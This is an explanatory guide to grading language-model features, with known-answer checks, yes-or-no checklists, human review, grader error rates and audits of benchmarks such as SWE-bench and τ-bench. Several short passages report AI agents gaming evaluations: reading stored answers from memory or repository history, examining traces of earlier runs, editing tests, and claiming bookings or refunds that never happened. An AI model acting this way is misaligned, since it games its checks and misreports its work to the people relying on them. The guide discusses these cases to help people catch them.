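# Known-answer checks, yes-or-no checklists and human review: evaluating language-model features

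## What are the three ways of grading a language-model feature?

A language-model feature is a part of a software product whose output comes from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Examples include a support assistant that answers customers and a tool that summarises meetings or pulls dates and sums out of invoices. Besides the model, the feature also includes its written instructions (the prompt), the tools the model can call, the documents it retrieves and the ordinary code around them, any of which can cause a bad output.

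Teams that build language-model features need to know how often the output is good. They can't test it quite as they test other software, because the same input can produce different wording on each run, and many wordings may be right. So they grade outputs, mostly in three ways: a program compares the output with a known answer, a grader goes through a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, or people read the output and judge it. Practitioners call all of this "evals", a word they also use for public benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. But a model's score on graduate-level science questions is very little evidence of whether a shop's assistant cancels the right order.

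### One reply, three verdicts

An invented refund assistant for an online shop will serve as an example. Customers write to it in a chat window. It can look up their orders, read the shop's refund policy and issue refunds through a tool connected to the shop's database. One customer bought a kettle for $48 and some mugs for $22, and the kettle arrived cracked. The customer wants the money back, and also says the kettle was a present for Saturday and asks whether a new one could arrive by then.

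The policy allows a full refund for a damaged item, requires the customer to agree before the refund goes out, and lists five to seven working days as the time for the money to reach a card. The assistant offers $48, the customer agrees, and the final reply reads: "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. I've refunded $48.00 to your card, and you should have it within two days. There is no need to send the kettle back."

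To grade this, the team needs a test case, which is one input plus whatever a grader needs to judge the output. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. Here the test case contains the customer's messages, the state of the order before the chat, and the correct refund, $48.00, which is the reference answer. The team also keeps a trace, the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and final output.

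The database check is the simplest. When the chat ends, a program looks up the refunds on this order and compares them with the reference answer. It finds one refund, of $48.00 for the kettle, so the reply passes. The program doesn't check the reply's wording, because a reply can report an action that never happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent (a model that acts through tools) can end a chat with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

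Researchers use the same kind of check at a larger scale. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had support agents deal with customers simulated by a language model, in tasks that included 115 from retail. They wrote each task so that the shop's policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final state of the database, then compared the actual state with that one. Where the customer needed particular facts, they also searched the agent's messages for them. Yao and colleagues point out that passing might be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent may issue the right return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state.

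A checklist can cover that gap. Suppose the shop's list has four questions:

- Does the reply state the sum of the refund? Yes.
- Did the customer agree before the assistant issued the refund? Yes, though only the trace shows it.
- Does the reply give the waiting time that the policy gives? No. It promises two days.
- Does the reply explain what to do with the broken item? Yes.

A checklist rubric is a list like this one, where each criterion gets a yes or a no for a given output. The reply meets three of the four criteria, and the customer will probably get in touch again on day three.

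Then a member of the shop's support staff reads the whole trace and notices that the customer never got an answer about Saturday. The checklist has no question about whether the reply dealt with everything the customer raised, and the database has no record of it. The reviewer may well consider this the reply's worst fault. The same reply has therefore passed the known-answer check, scored three out of four on the checklist and failed human review, though none of the graders made a mistake.

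### The standard, and who applies it

The usual names for the three methods run two questions together. "Known-answer check" and "checklist" name a standard, the thing a grader holds the output against. "Human review" names who does the grading. A team can choose the two separately, and most combinations exist. For the refund assistant they look like this:

| Standard | A program applies it | A model applies it | A person applies it |
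|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Compares the refund in the database with the stored $48.00 | Decides whether a reply about the returns deadline means the same as a stored answer | Makes the same comparison by reading |
| Listed criteria | Searches the reply for internal customer numbers | Fills in the four-question checklist | Fills in the same checklist |
| Overall judgement | No real case: a program needs a rule | Picks the better of two replies | Reads the trace and notes what is wrong |

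A model that grades outputs is called a model grader or, more commonly, an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). How closely its verdicts match people's has to be measured. A person can also use a checklist to grade. *Your mental model for AI testing*, a guide for web programmers from Google's Chrome for Developers, defines a rubric as a set of criteria or scoring guidelines for a judge, "human or AI". It treats comparison with a known good response as a separate type of evaluation, suited to translation or technical facts.

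The same text can also serve as both a reference answer and a rubric. In *Building evals*, a tutorial for Claude's developers, Albert (2024) gives each test question a "golden answer". For a question about who won the Super Bowl, this is a fact, while for a request to design a workout, it is a list of requirements, including 50 repetitions of pulling exercises for the legs and ten minutes of core work. Albert first has a person grade against these texts, then gives the same texts to a model and calls them the rubric. In Anthropic's *Empirical performance evaluations*, a golden answer may be either a string that the output must match exactly or an example of a perfect answer for a human or model grader to compare with the output.

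Programs can also apply a criterion, as long as somebody can write it down as a rule. Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, describes an assistant for estate agents that was not supposed to show users the long identifiers attached to database records. A one-line pattern search catches any that appear in its output. There is no right answer on file, but such tests usually count as ground-truth checks, along with the database comparison, because a program can settle them without judgement.

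People can also check a model's grading. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had models go through customer-support and coding traces step by step and flag any error that could make the task fail. Three experienced data scientists then gave each flag one of three labels: spot on, right about the place but poorly reasoned, or something the model should not have flagged. The models were therefore applying an open-ended standard, while the human reviewers chose from a fixed set of labels.

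Keeping the two questions apart matters most when a score changes. Suppose the shop replaces its human reviewers with a model and, in the same week, swaps free reading for the four-question list. The share of replies that pass rises from 80% to 90%. The model may be more lenient than the people were, or the list may leave out faults they used to notice, like the unanswered question about Saturday. If the shop realises that it changed two things, it can find out which explanation is right by having a person fill in the list for some of the same replies.

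The threefold split is older than these products. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, sorted methods into human judges, metrics that measure the overlap between an output and a human-written text, and metrics that use a trained model. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) places LLM judges in the trained-model group. A table in *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation* (2022) is closer to the grid above because it sorts metrics both by who evaluates and by whether they need a reference text.

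People who build products use two versions of the three-way division. In March 2024 Husain, a consultant, described three levels: unit tests (small automatic checks that run whenever the code changes), evaluation by models and people, and A/B tests, in which a team gives different users different versions and compares what they do. He ordered the levels by cost, which is why models and people share one. In January 2026 Anthropic instead sorted by grader, into code-based, model-based and human, and put A/B tests under human. Albert's tutorial had used nearly the same three headings a few weeks before Husain's post. The two schemes don't match because Husain's concerns how often to run a test, while Anthropic's concerns who or what grades it.

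### False passes and false fails

Any grader can make two kinds of error. It can pass a bad output (a false pass) or fail a good one (a false fail). With the refund assistant, a false pass means customers keep getting a wrong promise about their money, while a false fail leads someone to try to fix a reply that was fine.

Suppose the head of support has carefully labelled 100 replies, and the shop treats those labels as the truth. A model grader then gives its own verdict on each:

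| | Truly good (90 replies) | Truly bad (10 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 85 correct passes | 5 false passes |
| Grader fails it | 5 false fails | 5 correct fails |

Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes, here 85 out of 90, or 94%. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The grader judges 90 of the 100 outputs correctly, but it passes half of the bad ones.

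Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definitions of both and gives the extreme case of a grader that passes everything. That grader has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and any feature it grades scores 100%, however bad the feature is.

Some sources treat a fault as the "positive" that the grader is trying to detect, as a medical test treats a disease, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. For example, Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* describes a grader that catches 8 of 10 failures and passes 95 of 100 good outputs, and reports a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 95%. In the terms used here, that grader has a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 95%. Anybody comparing two reports should check which outcome each treats as positive.

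Overall accuracy can even favour the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first grader caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable outputs. The second caught 57% of the violations and passed 92% of the acceptable outputs. The second had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most outputs were acceptable. The paper prefers the average of the two rates, known as sensitivity and specificity, which puts the first grader ahead, 0.81 to 0.75. That average weights both rates equally, which suits the paper's purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. A shop that loses far more from a wrong refund than from an hour of needless checking would want to look at the two rates separately.

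### Agreement beyond chance

Sensitivity and specificity require known correct grades to compare against. Often there are none, only two graders with equal standing, such as two members of the support staff who have read the same replies. Their agreement rate can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance alone would give. Take the same counts as before, but let the two graders now be colleagues. Both pass 85 of the 100 replies, both fail 5, and they split on 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. Each of them passes 90 replies in all and fails 10. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1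 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, so these two are less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both had passed 45 replies and both had failed 45, with the same number of splits (ten), they would still have agreed on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. For this reason, Husain, who had used raw agreement on a set where about half the outputs were failures, warns against it when failures are rare.

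Researchers have not agreed on whether 0.44 is good. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.44 is "moderate", but they offered no evidence for their cutoffs. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on a laboratory study, cites a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.44 is "weak".

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. The model grader with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 50% also has a kappa of 0.44 when measured against the head of support's labels, since the counts are the same. If the assistant improves until only 2 replies in 100 are bad, kappa drops to about 0.21 even if the grader's two rates don't change. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose a model grader, partly for this reason and partly because it measures consistency between two raters rather than accuracy. For example, two reviewers who both overlook the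 question about Saturday agree perfectly. Husain and Shankar accordingly reserve kappa for comparing several human annotators, and use the two separate rates to test an automated grader against human labels.

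## How do checks against known answers work, and when do they give the wrong verdict?

The database check on the kettle refund compared two amounts, and only $48.00 could pass. Many tasks have more than one correct output, so most checks have to allow some variation. The main decision in writing a check is how much to allow, because allowing too little fails good outputs and allowing too much passes bad ones.

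### How a program compares an output with an answer

The strictest known-answer check is an exact match, in which a program compares two strings character by character. It suits outputs with a short list of possible values. Suppose the refund assistant first sorts each message under "damaged", "late" or "changed mind". If the stored label is "damaged" and the model writes "Damaged.", an exact match fails it because of the capital letter and full stop. Programmers therefore normalise both strings first by converting them to lower case, stripping stray spaces and punctuation, and putting dates and sums into one format. But a program that strips all punctuation turns both $48.00 and $4,800 into 4800, so it treats the two refunds as equal.

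A looser version looks for the stored answer anywhere in the reply. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that this search must handle negation, since "we can't refund $48.00" contains the right sum. It must also handle an agent that lists every possible answer.

Numbers often need a tolerance. A refund should be right to the cent, but the result of a scientific program can shift slightly from run to run. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the results of published papers from the papers' code and data. Its builders ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should land 95% of the time. With three runs, the usual formula gives the average plus or minus about five standard deviations. But some programs produced exactly the same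 number every time, so the standard deviation was zero, the interval shrank to a single point, and answers with tiny rounding differences failed. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* described this fault in December 2025. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the stored answer was 96.124991….

When an output contains several items, the program compares two sets. Suppose the shop adds a step that reads long emails and extracts each item the customer wants to return, with the price paid. One customer writes about five items:

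| Reference answer | Extracted by the model | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| lamp, 40.00 | Lamp, $40 | Yes, after normalisation |
| towels, 18.00 | towels, 18.00 | Yes |
| toaster, 35.00 | toaster, 53.00 | No |
| tray, 12.50 | tray, 12.50 | Yes |
| teapot, 30.00 | (nothing) | No |

The program counts a record as correct only if both the item and the price match. Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of the records in the reference answer that the output contains, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Teams often combine the two in a single figure called F1, their harmonic mean:

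F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The shop may want to keep recall and precision separate, because low recall means customers have to write again about a teapot, while low precision means refunds of the wrong amount.

These figures depend on how the programmer set up the comparison. Without normalisation, the lamp would not match, so precision would fall to 50% and recall to 40%. If the program compared only the names of the items, precision would be 100% and recall 80%. If it required the whole list to match exactly, the output would fail.

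Some checks need no reference answer. *AI Evals* gives the examples of checking whether an output parses as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and whether a tool call has the correct arguments. For the email step, the program could require every record to have a name and a positive price, and every price to appear on the customer's order. The price rule would catch the toaster, since nothing on the order cost $53.00. The rules would not catch the missing teapot, and even an empty list would pass them.

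If the output is code, a program can run it. A unit test calls a piece of the code with chosen inputs and checks the result. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives an agent a bug report from a real open-source project and grades its change to the code (its patch) with tests the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, the regression tests, pass before the change and should still pass after it. The agent can write the patch in any way that passes the tests.

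A check of the final state of a database or a set of files, like the one on the kettle refund, allows even more variation, because the agent can reach that state by any route. The programmer has to decide how much of the state to compare. A program that checks only refunds on the kettle order won't detect that the assistant also cancelled the customer's next delivery. Comparing the whole database would catch the cancellation, but it could also fail a run over a harmless note on the customer's account.

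In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 496 runs from four benchmarks of tool-using agents and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. Two of the benchmarks rely on model graders. On BFCL, which compares an agent's calls and the resulting state with stored ones, 40 of 200 verdicts were wrong, partly because the program compared entire records when only some fields mattered to the request. On the retail part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong (eight false fails and three false passes).

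Narrower checks may give fewer wrong verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in a business system, and none of its 24 verdicts was wrong. WebArena checks answers, web addresses and the state of pages, and 5 of the 23 runs it had scored as failures were actually successful. The samples are small and the tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

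### Where reference answers come from, and how they go wrong

The shop can get many reference answers, such as the price of the kettle, from its own database, but a member of staff has to write the answers to questions about the returns policy. The reference answers in CORE-Bench come from running each paper's code. SWE-bench uses tests from the project developers' original fix for each bug.

People make many mistakes in this work. *SALUS* (2026) includes a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 of them (34%), only 21 of which BIRD's maintainers had changed in their own November 2025 update. Expert review beforehand still misses some errors. The creators of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, checked it over several rounds with nine specialists, yet *Who Guards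 the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 further defects that the creators then confirmed.

Often a question allows several answers but the reference contains only one. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) gives the example of a column called "total amount", which could mean the total before tax, after tax or with shipping. Anyone building an invoice extractor will meet the same ambiguity and should settle it in the prompt before storing reference answers.

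A reference answer can also be wrong. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent replied $708, the correct sum of $402 and $306. But the checking program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that the run failed even though the agent had taken all the right actions and left the database in the right state.

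Correct answers can also go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, every test case about a customer returning an item on day 20 will have the wrong reference answer. The maintainers of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder relative of SWE-bench, removed some unit tests that "required the year 2025". One CORE-Bench task became impossible when a dataset disappeared from the web. In Dong and colleagues' sample, the problem was worst in AssistantBench, where agents look up answers online. Broken tasks caused 5 of its 23 failures, with obstacles such as defunct search engines and pages that block automated visitors.

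One low-effort way to find bad reference answers is to look at the test cases where a capable model answers confidently and scores zero. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, used this method. The paper acknowledges that it gives no overall error rate. The method also misses any wrong reference answer that a wrong output happens to match. The revisers left about 95 disputed answers in place because they couldn't prove them wrong.

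### Good outputs that fail

A strict comparison can fail good work even when the reference answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to repairs in the grading and the tasks, together with a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. According to the benchmark team's post, replacing the team's scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, raised the score from 42% to 78% before any changes to the grading. The team then regraded eight tasks by hand as correct and removed the task with the missing dataset, which raised the score to 95%. The scaffold therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise. The remaining 17 points are still a large error for a benchmark whose builders had validated every paper by hand.

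Nobody had noticed the faults because the best agent scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and few agents got far enough to run into them. Opus 4.5 did, and it often used a correct technique that the team hadn't foreseen. A shop that moves its assistant to a stronger model could have the same problem, and might easily take the new failures as a sign that the assistant had got worse.

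Opus 4.5 also "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user than the expected one, but an airline might disagree. Whether this was a false fail depends on whether the policy's owner would accept the loophole, and someone has to decide that before a program can grade the task.

Many other false fails come from hidden requirements. SWE-bench's tests were written for one particular fix, so they can check details that the bug report never mentions. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests load. This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a 500-task subset that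 experts had already screened for such faults. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole subset, since o3 would be expected to fail faulty tasks more often. But even if all the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty.

A task's instructions can also contradict its grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

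A failed patch may simply be wrong, so counting failures doesn't show how many good outputs a strict test rejects. To estimate that number, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, rewrote the tests and ran them again. Two models read each bug report with its tests and judged whether some reasonable fix would fail. Both flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model then loosened the test requirements that the reports had left open. When Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best entries on the leaderboard, 61% passed.

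Aggarwal and Hu ran a control because looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair. They loosened the tests in the same way on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The strictness of the original tests therefore seems to explain a good part of the 61%, though Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gain in scores, up to 12 percentage points, as an upper bound. A patch that passes a looser test can still be wrong in the part the test no longer covers.

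### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI wanted to know how many of the tasks were sound.

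An automated filter first went through the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran tests and looked into how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

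The faults fell into four main types:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the description doesn't specify, so working solutions fail.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

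The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space but the hidden test required two.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. These were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agent-assisted review flagged them for 4.1% (about 30 tasks). The engineers also gave tasks several labels more often. When the agent-assisted review had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. OpenAI concludes that the agents found the same broad problems but undercounted tasks with more than one.

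Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. Lenient tests are the fault the filter is most likely to have missed, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few of those. Aggarwal and Hu used two models to review all 731 tasks, and the models flagged 258 (35%) for overly strict tests alone. Nobody has measured how often those models flag sound tasks in this benchmark, so we can't tell which of the two estimates is closer to the truth.

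### Bad outputs that pass

People investigate failures but seldom reread successes, so false passes are harder to find. Dong and colleagues, for instance, sampled only failed runs, so their audit contains no false passes.

Some bad outputs pass because the tests are too weak to catch them. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries. Projects also require more of code than passing tests. METR found that maintainers rejected code that had passed.

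An agent can also pass without doing anything. τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The refund assistant's database check has the same flaw. When a customer asks for money back after the deadline, an assistant that has crashed passes the check because the database should stay unchanged.

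An agent that takes some action can also pass by accident without completing the task. In one τ²-bench test, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making either return. Vaghasiya and colleagues report that the run passed because the database hadn't changed and nothing in the test case explicitly required the returns.

A check against known answers can give the wrong verdict when the model is able to find the answer and copy it. Zhu and colleagues recount that KernelBench, in which models write code for graphics chips, left correct results in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read them. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after it found that some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history of changes. Anthropic saw Claude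 gain an unfair advantage in internal tests by examining the history left by earlier runs. Outputs obtained this way can be entirely correct, so a stricter comparison wouldn't catch the problem. The team has to remove the answers from the agent's reach, start each run in a clean environment and read some of the traces of runs that passed.

### Testing the check itself

A check is a program, so a team can test it before relying on it. The team can start by running the check on a reference solution, a complete output that it knows to be good. If the reference solution fails, the test case or the grader is faulty. Anthropic recommends having a reference solution for every task, and adds that when a strong model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

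A reference solution proves only that one good output can pass, so the team should add good outputs that look different. For the email step, these might be the five records in another order, or "tea pot" for "teapot". The team also needs outputs that must fail, such as an empty reply, a $48.00 refund on the wrong order, or a polite message about a refund that isn't in the database. *AI Evals* calls for examples that should pass and examples that should fail for every condition in a check.

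Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, applied this to a coding benchmark of 100 tasks. Their system builds a task only if the reference solution scores 1.00 and both the untouched code and a change that only adds comments score 0. Grading the untouched state is easy to copy, and it would have exposed the problem with τ-bench's empty replies. Thirty-five tasks also have alternative solutions that must pass, and 42 have lazy solutions that must score low. Thirty have cheating solutions that must fail, such as patches that edit the tests or recognise the inputs used for grading.

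If a good output fails a test because of an unstated requirement, the team can loosen the test or state the requirement. A looser test may pass wrong outputs. For example, one of Aggarwal and Hu's rewritten tests accepts any absolute file path that names the program pylint, even if the path is wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) mostly added the missing requirement to the task description instead. The additions could not reveal the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. A product team has an easier job because it can usually ask whoever owns the policy what the requirement is, then add it to the assistant's instructions.

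Anthropic also advises teams to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. A test that requires the refund assistant to look up the order before reading the policy will fail a run that read the policy first, even though this makes no difference to the customer. Some steps matter in themselves, such as getting the customer's agreement before issuing a refund. Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity. A reasonable rule is to check a step only if the shop would object to skipping it even when the result is right.

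The choice of test cases needs as much care as the grader. If 90 of the shop's 100 cases call for a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody scores 90%, and a team that keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score may well end up with that assistant. If 50 cases call for a refund and 50 don't, an assistant that refunds everybody scores 50%, as does one that never refunds anything. Anthropic faced this problem when testing web search in Claude. Testing only questions that need a search would have encouraged the model to search for almost everything, so the team included both questions that need one, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

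For the refund assistant, the shop could write its cases in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether a customer returns an unwanted lamp one day before the deadline or one day after. It should also report the results for valid and invalid claims separately, because an average of 75% could come from an assistant that handles every valid claim correctly but refunds half of the invalid ones.

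## How does a yes-or-no checklist turn quality into a score?

A program can check whether the customer got $48.00 back, but not whether the reply was helpful, because there is no stored answer to compare it with and two people may mean different things by "helpful". A checklist replaces that word with several narrower questions, and a scoring rule turns the answers into a result. Changing either the questions or the rule can change the result for the same reply.

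### Writing a criterion that graders can answer

A good criterion covers one requirement, describes something a grader can observe, and lets the grader decide from the output alone. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) applies the last rule strictly. A language model writes the checklists, and a model grader receives only the response and one criterion, without the question that prompted the response. The criterion therefore has to include anything else the grader needs.

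Suppose the shop's first draft includes these two:

- The reply is friendly, clear and complete.
- The information about the refund is correct.

The first contains three requirements, so a "no" doesn't show which one the reply missed. Graders will also disagree about what counts as friendly. The shop has to work out what it meant, and might end up with three criteria: the reply acknowledges the problem the customer reported (e.g. a cracked kettle), it states the refund amount, and it explains what to do with the broken item. A reply can meet all three and still sound cold. If that matters to the shop, it needs another criterion on tone, with examples of replies that fail it.

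A grader who doesn't have the policy can't answer the second criterion, even though it sounds objective. A better version is "The reply gives five to seven working days as the time for the money to reach the card." The shop's original checklist needs the same change, because it mentioned only "the waiting time that the policy gives". However, somebody must update the criterion whenever the policy changes, as with any reference answer.

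For an agent, "the output" often has to mean the whole trace, as with the criterion about the customer's agreement.

Graders disagree less when the criteria are concrete, but they still disagree sometimes. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 1,548 criteria for what 200 browser games should do. Each criterion described a behaviour that a player could see, such as enemies moving towards the player. Human graders agreed with each other on 91.4% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.68.

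Short examples inside a criterion also seem to help. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 criteria to grade the long reports that web-searching agents write on 101 research questions. Adding a few examples in brackets raised the agreement between model graders and people by one to three points out of 100. But agreement fell by about 20 points when a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples of its own. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant and emphasized.

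### Shared criteria, case criteria and penalties

Some criteria apply to every test case. For any refund, the shop can check whether the reply states the amount, then compare the results across hundreds of chats. Other criteria apply to a single case, such as whether the reply tells a particular customer if a new kettle could arrive by Saturday. These take more work because somebody has to read each case and write criteria for it.

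*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds in a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases. Physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case, and about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. Simple cases have more shared criteria. The team chose 30 based on a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones added minor details. A refund reply should need far fewer criteria.

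A negative criterion describes a fault, and a "yes" loses points. For example, the shop could deduct points if the reply shows an internal customer number. If it instead awarded points for "The reply does not show an internal customer number", an assistant that crashed and sent nothing would earn them. An empty reply meets every "does not" criterion, much as the agent with empty responses passed part of τ-bench. With a deduction, the empty reply gets no points for avoiding the fault.

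Most lists also give the criteria different weights. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5 points for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5, and call a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative.

### Adding up the answers

The usual score is the total of the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the most that a reply could earn:

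score = (points for positive criteria met − penalties) / (sum of all positive points)

Here is the kettle reply from the first section, which promised the money within two days:

| Criterion | Points | Answer | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed before the refund went out | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| The reply states the sum of the refund | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| The reply gives five to seven working days as the waiting time | 2 | No | 0 |
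| The reply explains what to do with the broken item | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The reply shows an internal customer number | −5 | No | 0 |

The reply earns 10 of 12 points, or 83%. It passes if the shop has set its pass mark at 80%, but fails if the shop requires a pass on every item, because the waiting time is wrong.

The weakness of a weighted sum is that minor merits can make up for a serious fault. On this short list, a refund without the customer's agreement would still fail, with 7 points out of 12. On a long list, one failure lowers the score much less. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and programming tasks. For each rubric, it calculated how much of the score a response could keep after failing the essential criterion with the lowest weight and meeting all the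 others. The average was 95%. A language model playing five experts had decided which criteria were essential, so the figure is only a guide. But on any list of 20 equally weighted criteria, a single failure lowers the score by 5%, however serious it is.

An all-must-pass rule has the opposite problem. If the assistant meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, only 60% of its replies will meet all ten. With 30 criteria, the share drops to 21%. One mistaken "no" from the grader will also fail a good reply. So the rule works best with a short list of things the shop won't accept.

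Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, still prefer it to a weighted sum. They report the share of outputs that pass every check, with the pass rate for each check underneath. If some faults are worse than others, they suggest two overall rates, one for faults that should block a release and one for faults the team can tolerate. They object to complicated weighted scores because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 feels like progress, but nobody can tell what improved for users. In the shop's case, the checks on the customer's agreement and the internal number could block a release, and the other three could go in the second group. The kettle reply would pass the first group and fail the second, which is more informative than a score of 83%.

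Labelling a criterion "mandatory" does not by itself stop a report that misses it from scoring well. *ResearchRubrics*, for example, adds mandatory criteria into the same sum as the rest. Sharma and colleagues point out that a total of 60% may mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish, and they report failures on mandatory criteria separately from failures on the others.

Zheng and colleagues tried a rule between the two extremes. A response that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets no credit. At 10 it gets 1/21 of full credit, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule. The threshold also favours uneven models, which a shop that cares about its worst replies wouldn't want. A model that meets 15 criteria every time scores 29%, while one that alternates between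 25 and 5 has the same average but scores 38%.

### HealthBench and what its scores mean

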